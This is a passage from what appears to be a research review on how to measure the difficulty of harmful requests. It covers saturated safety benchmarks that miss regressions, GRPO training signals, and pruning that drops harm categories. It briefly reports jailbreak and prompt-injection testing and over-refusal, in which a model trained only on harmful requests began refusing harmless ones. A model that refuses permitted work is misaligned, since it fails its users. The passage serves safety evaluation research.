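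In the medical study, Yang and colleagues had expert annotations only for the test sentences, so they used a model's predictions as the reference for the training sentences. On the test sentences, difficulty scores based on the model correlated at 0.57 to 0.71 with scores based on the experts. Dividing the observed correlations by these figures gives roughly corrected values of 0.42 to 0.60. This assumes that the model's errors were unrelated to how much the workers agreed, and it does not correct for noise in the workers' agreement. The real link may therefore be moderate rather than weak.

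A narrow range of difficulty also lowers correlations. If two scores have a correlation of 0.6 across all requests, the correlation will be about 0.35 in a subset chosen so that one score varies half as much. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix saw only prompts that classifiers had rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. Classifier uncertainty barely varies within that group, so it could hardly predict which prompts the students would dispute.

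Finally, some scores may describe requests while others describe responses. A request's average reward margin depends partly on the responses in its preference pairs, and annotators may be more certain about a request than about a response to it. A low correlation between annotators' votes on responses and a classifier's scores for requests therefore wouldn't show that the annotators and the classifier disagree about the requests or the responses.

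### One kind of difficulty or several?

Low correlations have two possible explanations. There may be several kinds of difficulty, or there may be one kind that every score measures badly.

Kwok and colleagues give the best evidence for a single kind of difficulty. When they averaged each score over many runs, one dimension explained about 85% of the variation across their difficulty scores, and every score contributed to it almost equally. Individual runs were much noisier. Even with scores averaged over five runs, 5% to 20% of the images moved between the easier and harder halves when they used a different five runs. Combining the scores into one did not make the ranking more stable, so repeated runs are still needed even with several kinds of score.

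But all of these were model-based scores for classifying photographs, and none measured human disagreement. The result suggests that different measures of how hard an item is for a model to learn are largely interchangeable, but it can't show that people find the same items hard. Kwok and colleagues also found that many images became significantly easier or harder when they changed the model's design, so even model difficulty is not a fixed property of an item.

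The results from Mickus and colleagues are harder to explain by noise. The highest correlation in their main task was 0.44. For noise to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to that level, the product of the two scores' reliabilities would have to be about 0.24. Both scores should be much more reliable than this implies, because each item has about 100 labels and the measures are averaged over a pool of models. A narrow range of scores may explain part of the gap, because the builders of the test set picked items on which the original annotators were divided. But the effect of that narrow range would have to be very strong to explain the results on MNLI, where no correlation was above 0.25.

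Different scores can also have different effects in training. When Yang and colleagues weighted sentences by predicted difficulty, accuracy, measured by F1, rose by 2.8 to 4.8 points. Weighting by predicted agreement among workers raised it by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. The gap suggests that the two scores measure different things, but it could also arise if the agreement score were a noisier measure of the same thing.

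The evidence favours at least two kinds of difficulty, one for models and one for people, which overlap only partly. This evidence comes almost entirely from photographs and general language, but there is reason to expect the same of harmful requests. A developer can train a model to refuse everything in a category that people argue about, which makes requests like A easy for the model but hard to label. Disguising a request can make it hard for the model but easy to label, as with request E.

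The three traits that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found describe models, so they don't show how many kinds of difficulty requests have. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes a test of individual requests, which takes models from different developers with the same overall ability and checks whether each request is equally hard for all of them. If a request is harder for one developer's models than for another's equally safe models, no single difficulty score can describe it.

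### The missing experiment

A direct test would need about 1,000 harmful requests, half of them plain and half disguised versions of the same requests. Researchers should draw them at random from many harm categories, without using any difficulty score. Experts should first remove requests that a model could acceptably answer, so that shared label errors don't create false agreement between the measures.

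The team would then score every request in five ways:

- **Failure rate:** 64 responses from each of five models, with people checking a sample of the judge's labels.
- **Loss and margin:** several preference pairs per request, all built by the same method and scored by models that did not train on them.
- **Annotator disagreement:** 40 raters per request, recruited from varied backgrounds.
- **Classifier uncertainty:** several guard models trained on different data.
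- **Attack tier:** a grade for each disguise, assigned before anyone sees the responses.

This would take 320,000 model responses and 40,000 human ratings, slightly more ratings than DICES collected for 350 conversations. The models used for failure rates should differ from those used for loss and uncertainty, so that the scores don't share one model's peculiarities.

The researchers would estimate reliability by splitting the responses, raters, pairs and classifiers into random halves and comparing the scores from each half. A second team could grade the attack tiers independently. The researchers should report the correlation between every two measures, before and after correcting for noise, and how much the measures overlap in the hardest tenth of requests. They should also repeat the comparison within each harm category, because two measures might agree only that some categories are harder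 than others.

If the corrected correlations were close to 1, a dataset builder could use whichever measure took the least effort to collect and put the effort saved into repeated measurements. If failure rate and annotator disagreement had a correlation of 0.4 despite both being highly reliable, more measurement would not make them agree, and the builder would have to decide which kind of difficulty the dataset was meant to capture.

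## Does an easy label hide risky categories from evaluation?

A safety test is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum on it. Developers then tend to consider it too easy and replace it with a test built from requests that recent models answered badly. The new test is better at showing progress, but it may omit harm categories that models used to handle well. If a later model handles an omitted category worse than its predecessor did (a regression), the new test won't show it.

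### From the standard set to Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's system cards, which describe how it tested new models, show that it has replaced its test sets several times. The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports results on two sets of harmful requests. On the standard set, the older GPT-4o gave safe responses 99% of the time and the new o1 did so 100% of the time, so the set barely separated them. On a harder "challenge" set, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1 scored 92%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* still used both sets in April 2025.

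Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a harder test called Production Benchmarks, which uses long conversations modelled on real ones. OpenAI described the standard set as "relatively saturated" and planned to stop publishing its results. The card no longer included the challenge set. The table shows how often ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser, gave safe responses on the old and new tests.

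| Category | Standard set | Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 100% | 82.6% |
| Violent crime | 100% | 93.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% | 85.4% |
| Self-harm (two groups in the new test) | 100% | 90.8% and 94.7% |
| Personal data (two groups in the old test) | 98.8% and 99.6% | 93.2% |

The perfect scores on the standard set hid real weaknesses, which is a good argument for replacing it. The standard set was also a poor guide to which categories were weakest. Personal data had the only imperfect scores on that set, but it ranked fourth of eleven categories on the new one.

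OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on the new test's categories for threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual responses and judged that they broke the policy but were low in severity.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still uses Production Benchmarks. It also retires two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Astra already scores 99.99% on one of the tests OpenAI kept, so that test may need replacing too.

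A model can reach a near-perfect score on a test by learning the kinds of attack the test contains, so such a score doesn't always mean that developers have solved the problem. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that its prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they couldn't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

### Hard conversations and ordinary traffic

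OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. Since at least the GPT-5.4 card, it has warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, gave unsafe responses in 5.2% of the benchmark's conversations about sexual content. OpenAI forecast that the model would produce disallowed sexual content in about 0.07% of ordinary responses. A large gap is expected because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with sex.

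Building a test from past failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 5% of requests, but on different ones. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in one of Astra's jailbreak tests, whose prompts came from automated attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which helps show whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

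To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the model rewrite the last response in each, and labels the results automatically. It leaves out conversations that include images or come from users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 responses.

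On Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol handled sexual content slightly better than GPT-5.5 (94.8% safe responses against 94.4%). In the traffic forecast, however, disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The increase was statistically significant, but OpenAI used a lenient threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing many categories. With ten categories, that threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if nothing had changed. If the increase is real, a developer who looked only at the hard conversations would have missed it.

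The opposite happened with self-harm in the August update to the same card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). In long simulated conversations designed to be difficult, the share of safe responses fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and was still investigating the difference. One possible reason is that such conversations are rare. If they made up one in 10,000, a fall of 6.6 points would add fewer than seven bad responses per million, which an online trial could easily miss.

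Plain harmful requests can cause more total harm than elaborate ones because they are so much more common, though a rare, difficult conversation can still matter a great deal to the person in it. Suppose users send a chatbot a million plain harmful requests and a thousand elaborate ones. A 1% failure rate on the plain requests produces 10,000 harmful responses, while a 30% failure rate on the elaborate ones produces 300. The harmful responses to elaborate requests would have to be about 33 times as damaging, on average, to do as much total harm. If the failure rate on plain requests then doubled to 2%, a test made only of elaborate requests would not detect the change.

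### The category missing from Anthropic's harder test

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April 2026, did better on the harder of two tests. The table shows how often it and two earlier models responded harmlessly to harmful single-message requests.

| Model | Standard set | Higher-difficulty set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 99.14% |
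| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.53% | 99.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 99.19% |

Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's lower score on the standard set almost entirely to requests about illegal and controlled drugs. The model responded inappropriately to more than 25% of these, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. The higher-difficulty set, whose prompts state their aims less openly, had no drug category. That set is also only in English, but language doesn't explain the difference in scores, because Mythos Preview scored 97.64% on the standard set's English prompts, slightly below its overall result.

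Anthropic added drug requests to the standard set for Mythos Preview but reused the higher-difficulty set from the Opus 4.6 release, which had never included them. This is not a case of a developer dropping a category for being easy and missing a later regression, but it shows the risk of relying only on the harder test. If Anthropic had retired its standard set as saturated after Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview would have looked about as safe as its predecessors.

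Some of the drug failures may have been fairly mild. Anthropic was still testing drug requests in September 2026, and its strict grading counted some advice on safer injection against Claude Fable 5.1. If it graded Mythos Preview the same way, the 25% could include responses that many public health workers would defend. Opus 4.6 still did much better on the same test, so strict grading can't explain the regression.

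None of the system cards discussed here documents a regression in a category that the developer had stopped testing because it was considered easy. This is only weak evidence that such regressions don't happen, because a developer who no longer tests a category has no result to report.

### How an average hides a weak category

A large failure in one category has little effect on an average. If a test gives equal weight to 16 categories, and a model scores 99.5% on fifteen of them and 74% on the last, the average is

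(15 × 99.5% + 74%) ÷ 16 = 97.9%

That is almost exactly Mythos Preview's result. A ten-point fall in one category would lower the average by only about 0.6 points, so a reader who saw only the average might reasonably conclude that the model fails about 2% of the time in every category.

An average can also stay almost the same while one category gets much worse. On Production Benchmarks, the share of safe responses about gore fell from 80.0% for the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 to 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The simple average of the eight categories barely moved, from 93.1% to 93.0%, because small gains in other categories offset the drop. OpenAI publishes a score for every category and itself pointed out the decline in gore.

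Category scores can also be imprecise, because each may rest on few requests. By the usual 95% bound, a model with no failures on 50 requests could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%. OpenAI's extremism category probably contains only 53 conversations, since every extremism score in the May, July and August 2026 tables is a multiple of 1/53.

Three successive reasoning models scored 100% on extremism, and then GPT-5.5 scored 92.5%, or four failures in 53. The drop may well be chance. OpenAI's May card describes a paired test that counts the conversations on which one model fails and the other doesn't. If the older model had no failures, the newer one would need at least six, or 11% of the 53, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test would usually miss a real rise in the failure rate from near zero to 5%.

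Changes to the list of categories make regressions harder to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) merged hate with harassment and renamed violence as gore to avoid confusion with requests for help with violent acts, and it explains both changes. The 2025 table included personal data, but the tables published in May, July and August 2026 don't, and their notes don't mention the change. OpenAI may have had a good reason or may test this category elsewhere, but readers can't use the tables to check whether newer models protect personal data as well as older ones did.

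### Self-harm in longer conversations

A test's format can hide a weak category as effectively as an average can. Anthropic tested the same three models on suicide and self-harm using both single messages and multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Single messages: harmless responses | Several turns: appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.58% | 94% (±7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.48% | 76% (±12) |
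| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.41% | 64% (±14) |

On single messages, the models are nearly equal and the category looks solved, but over several turns, Opus 4.6 responded inappropriately in more than a third of the conversations. The margins of error are wide because the test is small. If they are ordinary 95% margins, Anthropic used only about 45 to 50 conversations per model. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

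Before running this test, Anthropic had also replaced its judge with separate ones for suicide and self-harm. It did so because earlier checks had found that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed directing people to crisis services or used language that supported their reluctance to seek help. The new judges were better at catching these faults. A category can thus look easy because the judge misses the mistakes models make in it. Anthropic rescored the older models under the new rules, which kept the comparison fair.

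In the system card for the later models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with them largely by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions the chatbot receives there, and planned to improve the training of future models. Other companies' products use their own system prompts, so they would not automatically get the same protection.

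### Why builders discard requests that every model refuses

Some benchmark builders remove easy requests before anyone uses the test. The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) does this in SSPBench Safety, a set of adversarial prompts that it regenerates periodically. A language model writes candidate prompts on a range of topics, and automated checks remove those that are unclear, trivial or off topic. QCRI then runs the rest on a panel of models and drops any prompt that all of them refuse or all of them answer. It also drops prompts that closely resemble existing public ones and prefers prompts that would change the models' ranking.

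Leaving out easy requests makes sense for a test meant to rank models. A request that every model refuses adds the same amount to every score and makes real differences look smaller. Suppose two models both pass 900 of 1,000 requests, and on the other 100 they score 80% and 60%. Their overall scores are 98% and 96%, so a 20-point gap shrinks to two. Generating and judging the 900 extra responses also costs money. Testers can often reduce this cost by using item response theory to pick the most informative requests.

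Removing old public prompts also helps because developers may have trained their models on them. A high score on fresh prompts is better evidence that a model can recognise harm in requests it hasn't seen before.

But models learn to refuse easy requests, and further training can undo this, as it partly did when Gupta and colleagues trained a model on ordinary harmless requests. A benchmark that had discarded the easy requests because every model used to refuse them would not have shown the change. SSPBench is partly protected because QCRI runs new candidates on the panel each time it regenerates the set. If a panel model starts to answer requests of a kind that the whole panel used to refuse, they can pass the filter again. That doesn't help if the regression occurs only in a model outside the panel.

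The filter can also remove requests that are not especially easy. If each of five panel models answers a request harmfully 10% of the time, and each gets one attempt, all five would refuse it 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and QCRI would then discard it.

Dropping the requests that every model answers is probably riskier. Many may be harmless questions that the generator wrongly presented as harmful, and removing those improves the test. The rest are harmful requests that no model on the panel refuses. These don't help rank the models, but they are the requests developers most need to know about.

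QCRI's final selection keeps prompts from being too similar in wording, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum number in each harm category. If models handle most requests about one kind of harm well, the filters could leave only a handful of prompts on it, too few for a reliable category score.

### Keeping a small regression set

A developer can use a hard test to measure progress and keep a smaller set of old requests to catch regressions. OpenAI says it did something similar with attacks when it checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. A set of plain requests would work the same way, with a fixed minimum number in every harm category, including those that current models handle almost perfectly.

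The minimum number of requests per category matters because a dataset of several thousand requests can still include very few about a rare harm. If the developer investigates a category whenever a model fails on at least three requests in it, a category with only two requests can never trigger an investigation.

| Requests in the category | Failure rate still possible after no failures | Chance of an alarm at a true rate of 1% | At 2% | At 5% |
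|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1% | 8% | 46% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8% | 32% | 88% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 58% | 94% | Over 99% |

With 300 requests in each of 16 categories, the set would have 4,800 requests. If a model's normal failure rate were 0.1% in every category, the developer would get a false alarm in about one release in 18. Setting the alarm to go off after a single failure would make it more sensitive, but it would then go off in at least one category for nearly every release. For the most severe harms, such as biological weapons, a developer might accept that and have someone read every failure.

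Single-message tests cost little to keep running. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut its higher-difficulty set from 5,000 harmful prompts per policy area to 1,000, and the overall score still had a margin of error of only 0.11 percentage points. Shrinking a saturated test this way saves most of the money and keeps every category. Long conversations cost more to run and judge, so a developer would probably have to test fewer of them and would notice only large regressions.

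The regression on drugs was large enough that 50 requests would have caught it. Opus 4.6 would have failed on two or three of them at most, and Mythos Preview on about 13. For a regression of that size, including the category in the test matters much more than having hundreds of requests for it.

Developers should also compare each new model with both its predecessor and a fixed standard. In OpenAI's May 2026 table, the share of safe responses about sexual content involving minors fell from 92.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 90.8%, 84.5% and then 81.0% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI compared the last model with the one before it and found no statistically significant change in this category. A series of small declines can pass each such check and still add up to a large one. A fixed minimum of 90%, for example, would have flagged the third model. An update later that May scored 99.1%.

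If developers train on the requests in a permanent set, or on close copies of them, a model can pass by recognising the wording. Keeping the requests private and rewording some for each release reduces that risk, though rewording can change a request's difficulty. Policies also change, so a request that broke the rules in 2024 may be acceptable in 2026. The developer then has to update the labels and retest older models, as Anthropic did after reorganising its child safety tests to match a new policy.

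A regression set also can't reveal a weakness in a category it doesn't include. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's problem with drugs because it had just written a test for them. When Anthropic added 12 harder cases to its test of malicious coding requests, earlier models did not consistently refuse the new ransomware requests. Opus 4.6 refused 83.3% of the malicious requests in the expanded test, and Mythos Preview refused 96.7%.

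OpenAI found similar gaps in August 2026, when it first published tests of its rules for teenagers. The ChatGPT model then in use followed those rules in 63.5% of difficult conversations about eating disorders and 72.5% of those about age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Its replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 80.8% and 86.5%. By keeping these requests in a permanent test set, a developer can check whether later models maintain the improvement, even after scores approach 100% and the test no longer helps rank new models.

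## What does training lose when data are selected by difficulty?

Removing easy requests from training data can create a weakness that a test without easy requests can hide. A developer can use a difficulty ranking in four ways, each based on a different assumption about what a model learns from.

| Policy | Assumption about learning | Effect on the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the easy requests | A model learns from its mistakes and keeps what it already does well | Requests the model handles disappear |
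| Drop the hard requests | A model learns from examples within its reach, and harder ones do damage | Requests the model handles badly disappear |
| Reorder | Easy examples prepare a model for hard ones | Every request stays |
| Reweight | Every example teaches something, but some teach more | Every request stays, but some count for less |

Gupta and colleagues mostly followed the first policy, Selective DPO follows the second, and the Staged-Competence method of Kumar and colleagues follows the third.

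Whether it is better to keep the hard examples or the easy ones can depend on the amount of data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a mathematical theory of a simple classifier and experiments on photographs. Keeping the hard examples worked better when data were plentiful, and keeping the easy ones did when data were scarce. A model trained on few examples still has to learn the general pattern, while one trained on many has already learned it and gains more from the exceptions.

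The experiments did not include language models. But if the same holds for harmful requests, a developer with 100,000 requests about fraud and 200 about elder abuse should keep the hard fraud requests and the easy elder abuse ones, which a single difficulty cutoff for the whole dataset can't do.

### Groups of responses that teach nothing

Reinforcement learning can stop using easy requests without anyone deciding that it should. In this kind of training, a model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A popular version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each request and compares them with one another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, analyse what this does to safety training. The method gives each response an advantage, which determines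 how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A tiny constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.

Suppose a safe response earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. If one of eight responses is harmful, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Each safe response has an advantage of 0.38 and the harmful one has an advantage of −2.65, so training pushes strongly against it. If all eight are safe or all eight are harmful, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0.

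If a request has a failure rate f and each group has G responses, the chance of a uniform group is

(1 − f)^G + f^G

At a 2% failure rate, 85% of groups of eight responses are all safe or all harmful, and the model learns nothing about safety from them. The last column of the table gives the average number of responses needed to get at least one safe and one harmful response, using the formula 1 ÷ (f(1 − f)) − 1 from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), where f is the failure rate.

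| Failure rate | Uniform groups of eight | Average responses needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 85% | 50 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 50% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 98% | 85% | 50 |

Gupta and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, not GRPO. But at the failure rates they measured on the 8B Llama model, if GRPO sampled eight responses per request, the responses to about 70% of their 5,000 requests would be all safe or all unsafe on the first pass. Nearly all of those groups would be all safe.

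The share of problems that the model solves on every attempt grows as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), which trains a model on mathematics problems, reports that the number of these problems rises steadily. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the rise levels off because the model keeps getting mixed results on some problems. In safety training, the later updates would likewise come mostly from the categories in which the model still fails.

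### Skipping a request or deleting it

When every response in a group is safe, there is no mistake to correct, so the group is not always a loss. A request that stays in the training set can also become useful again. If other updates raise its failure rate from 2% to 20%, about 83% of its groups will be mixed, and training will start to correct the problem. This works only if the request comes up often enough. In a run with three passes through the data, 62% of requests with a 2% failure rate would never produce a mixed group.

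When DAPO fills each batch, it skips problems whose sampled answers all get the same reward and samples other problems in their place. If a developer instead filters the requests once, before training, a deleted request cannot return to the training data if the model later gets worse at it.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter of this second kind. The team sampled eight responses from the model Qwen3-4B to each harmful request in WildJailbreak, then removed every request whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 requests when the model reasoned before answering and 6,700 when it did not. If the team started with all 132,778 harmful requests in WildJailbreak's training set, it kept about 10% and 5% of them, respectively. The report doesn't give separate counts for the removed requests with all-safe responses and those with all-unsafe responses. Both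 groups were probably large, because one judge rated the untrained model safe on 59% to 65% of test prompts.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) selected 700 of about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and reports that training on them achieved safety comparable to training on the full set, which had reduced attack success to between 1.0% and 2.5%. This is good evidence that most of the examples were redundant for those tests. But a category that made up 1% of the original data would have only about seven examples in a random sample of 700, and an average attack success rate would hardly show whether seven were enough for that category.

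Two experiments suggest that dropping easy requests does harm when the model has not already been through safety training. Gupta and colleagues took two safety-trained models and trained them further, using only disguised requests that the models sometimes failed. The models also improved on ClearHarm's plainly worded requests, where harmful responses fell from 1.1% to 0.1% for the 8B model and from 8.0% to zero for the 3B model. The model in *WildTeaming at Scale* had no earlier safety training, and after training it still often failed on plain requests unless its training data included some.

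Dropping easy requests therefore seems fairly safe when a model already refuses them and the remaining data still teach refusal. It becomes risky when later training doesn't teach refusal. After Gupta and colleagues trained the 3B model only on ordinary harmless requests, its failure rate on ClearHarm rose from 8.0% to as much as 16.6%.

### Two methods that respond to difficulty

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with groups of eight to train a small model to reason about a request before answering. Training included 800 attacks written to defeat the starting model. For harmful requests, any response that a moderation filter scored below 0.1 for harm earned the full reward of 1, so a one-line refusal earned as much as a careful answer.

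When trained on harmful requests alone, the model quickly reached the maximum reward, gave much shorter responses, and began to refuse harmless requests. Mixing in ordinary requests and harmless requests that look harmful, with a separate reward for being helpful, fixed this. In runs with between 10% and 90% harmful requests, a larger harmful share made the model safer, but it also refused more and reasoned less. The resulting models, with 1.5 billion parameters, balanced safety and helpfulness better than Llama models with 8 billion.

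The trained model's reasoning also varied in length across harm categories. On SORRY-Bench, it averaged 290 tokens (words or word fragments) for hate speech requests and 457 for requests for advice that calls for a qualified professional. Length is only a rough sign of difficulty, but a gap this wide suggests that selecting data by difficulty would remove a larger share of some categories than of others.

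Cheng, Ma and Wang (2025), in *HAIR*, used reweighting instead. They built a dataset with more than 10,000 examples in each of seven harm categories, trained a reward model for each category, and multiplied every GRPO advantage by a hardness coefficient. One part of the coefficient is

σ(d) ÷ σ(average d in the category)

Here d is 1 minus the similarity between the model's response and a reference refusal, and σ is the function used in item response theory. If the average d is 0.4, a request with a d of 0.8 has a weight of 1.15 and one with a d of 0.1 has a weight of 0.88. Both requests keep substantial influence, so this weighting is much gentler than dropping either one. A second part depends on how clearly the reward model separates the reference refusals from the model's own responses.

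Cheng and colleagues call a request with a large d "simpler" and say they want to avoid overemphasising it, but their formula gives it more weight. If difficulty is measured by failure rate, such a request is probably hard, because the model's response is far from a refusal.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing HAIR's hardness coefficient lowered the score on a jailbreak test from 0.9055 to 0.8234, where higher is safer. This comparison is more trustworthy than those with other methods, because the main results table lists nearly identical rows of scores for three different baselines. Reweighting can't help when every response in a group earns the same reward, because the group's training signal is zero and stays zero at any weight. HAIR partly avoids this problem because its reward models give graded scores, so eight refusals will seldom earn exactly the same reward.

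### A category audit

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 harmful requests in three categories, and a developer keeps the harder half. The numbers are invented.

| Category | Original requests | Share above the cut | Harder half | Easier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 4,000 (40%) | 70% | 2,800 (56%) | 1,200 (24%) |
| Illegal drugs | 4,000 (40%) | 50% | 2,000 (40%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Weapons | 2,000 (20%) | 10% | 200 (4%) | 1,800 (36%) |

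The developer has discarded half of the data, including 90% of the weapons requests, so their share falls from 20% to 4%. Only 200 of them remain, whereas a random half would have kept about 1,000. Those 200 are also the unusual ones, perhaps long role-plays, so the training set may no longer contain any plain request for a bomb recipe.

The audit takes a few minutes if every request has a category label. But the safety studies that discard the most data report only totals, not counts by harm category. Gupta and colleagues give the number of requests on which each model never or always failed, and the Qwen3Guard report gives the number left after filtering. Kumar and colleagues discarded preference pairs because of safety labels, not difficulty, but this kind of cleaning can also skew the mix of categories. If both responses are unsafe in most of a category's pairs, most of that category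 will disappear.

### Evidence from image classification

The best evidence that selection by difficulty skews categories comes from image classifiers. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested several ways of pruning a training set, which means discarding the examples scored as least useful. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which a model's confidence varies most during training. When it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, some classes disappeared. It removed the most images from the classes on which the model was already least accurate. The method arguably had the best average accuracy on that dataset, but its accuracy on the worst class was very low.

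Other scores skewed the data in the opposite direction. One method counts how often a model learns an image and then forgets it. It removed more images from the easy classes and kept the classes better balanced. A developer therefore can't tell from the name "difficulty score" which categories will shrink.

Sorscher and colleagues compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and found that all of them made the classes less balanced, which hurt performance. They therefore used a rule that partly balanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments. In a preliminary check, they then found no large differences in how pruning affected individual classes. The balancing rule may have prevented such differences, so this finding doesn't contradict the results of Vysogorets and colleagues.

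*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by score generally works poorly when a developer keeps 30% or less of the data. The theory of Sorscher and colleagues suggests one reason: errors in the score limit how much data a developer can usefully discard. If the scoring model's boundary between two classes is 10 degrees off the true one, pruning stops helping once less than about 24% of the data remain. If it is 20 degrees off, pruning stops helping below 46%.

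These results may not carry over to safety training. An image classifier trained from scratch can't recognise a class it has never seen, while a chatbot may already refuse requests about weapons before safety training begins. Sorscher and colleagues also found that a pretrained image model fine-tuned on only 10% of CIFAR-10 could perform as well as one fine-tuned on the whole dataset. The image studies show that selecting data by difficulty can remove whole categories unnoticed, but they can't measure how much that harms a chatbot.

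### When the hardest requests disappear

Dropping the hard requests from the invented dataset has the opposite effect. The cybercrime share falls from 40% to 24%, and the weapons share grows from 20% to 36%. In a real dataset, the biggest losses may be in dual-use categories, where the same information has both harmful and legitimate uses. A question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could come from a worried parent or someone planning self-harm. Annotators may disagree about it, classifiers may be uncertain, and models may often give answers that a judge flags. A rule that drops hard items by any of these measures could remove it.

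A model trained only on clear cases would have to guess where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies. It might answer all borderline requests or refuse them all. Selective DPO's gains don't show whether this happens, because they come from general data.

The hardest requests can contribute little to GRPO training, just as the easiest do. In a preliminary experiment by Chen and colleagues, all eight responses were unsafe in half of the groups. Their models started out far less safe than the Llama models Gupta and colleagues used, which hardly ever failed on every attempt.

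When every response is unsafe, the reward gives no direction, but other terms in the training formula still change the model. One term keeps the model close to its starting point, and another, the entropy bonus, encourages variety. Chen and colleagues show that together they spread probability more evenly across the unsafe responses. If the two terms have equal weight and a model gives one unsafe answer 90% of the time and another 10%, the frequencies move toward 75% and 25%, which makes the model more varied but no safer.

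One remedy is to sample more responses until a safe one appears. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder problems more samples, and warns that discarding uniform groups narrows training to problems of medium difficulty. *COPO* (2025) similarly objects that small models may fail every attempt on most of their problems. But a request with a 98% failure rate needs about 50 responses on average to get a safe one, and more sampling doesn't help when the model always fails.

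Chen and colleagues instead gave the model a safe reference answer to imitate. Their full method reduced Qwen3-8B's average error to 1.88%, compared with 15.52% for ordinary GRPO. The average combines harmful responses on three tests with over-refusal on a fourth. Without the reference answers, the error was 4.68%, so they helped, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the method. Three general-purpose fixes for uniform groups did no better than ordinary GRPO.

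### Quotas, replay and harmless look-alikes

The simplest way to protect a category is to set a quota. If the developer in the invented example keeps the harder half of each category, 2,000 cybercrime requests, 2,000 drug requests and 1,000 weapons requests remain. Of the weapons requests, 800 are easier than the cutoff for the whole dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, these 800 still give the model refusals to imitate. In GRPO, most groups of sampled responses to them will be entirely safe, so the quota mainly preserves the chance to correct the model if it later gets worse.

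Quotas based on error rates would not protect an easy category. Vysogorets and colleagues set each class's quota in proportion to its error rate, then chose images at random within the class. When they discarded half of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, and average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. This works well for improving the weakest class. But if a model failed on 10% of the cybercrime requests, 5% of the drug requests and 1% of the weapons requests, the same rule would keep only about 160 weapons requests out of 5,000. To prevent regressions, a developer needs a fixed minimum for every category, however well the model does on it.

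Liu and colleagues used category quotas to cut the data for the guard model DT-Guard from about 1.12 million examples to 812,000 while preserving rare types of risk. They also held borderline cases at about 5% of the data, which protects contested items that dropping hard examples would remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large language model whose reinforcement learning data included a fixed 5% share of safety tasks, drawn from every harm category. The model still became worse at answering harmless requests during reinforcement learning, though a later stage reversed the trend.

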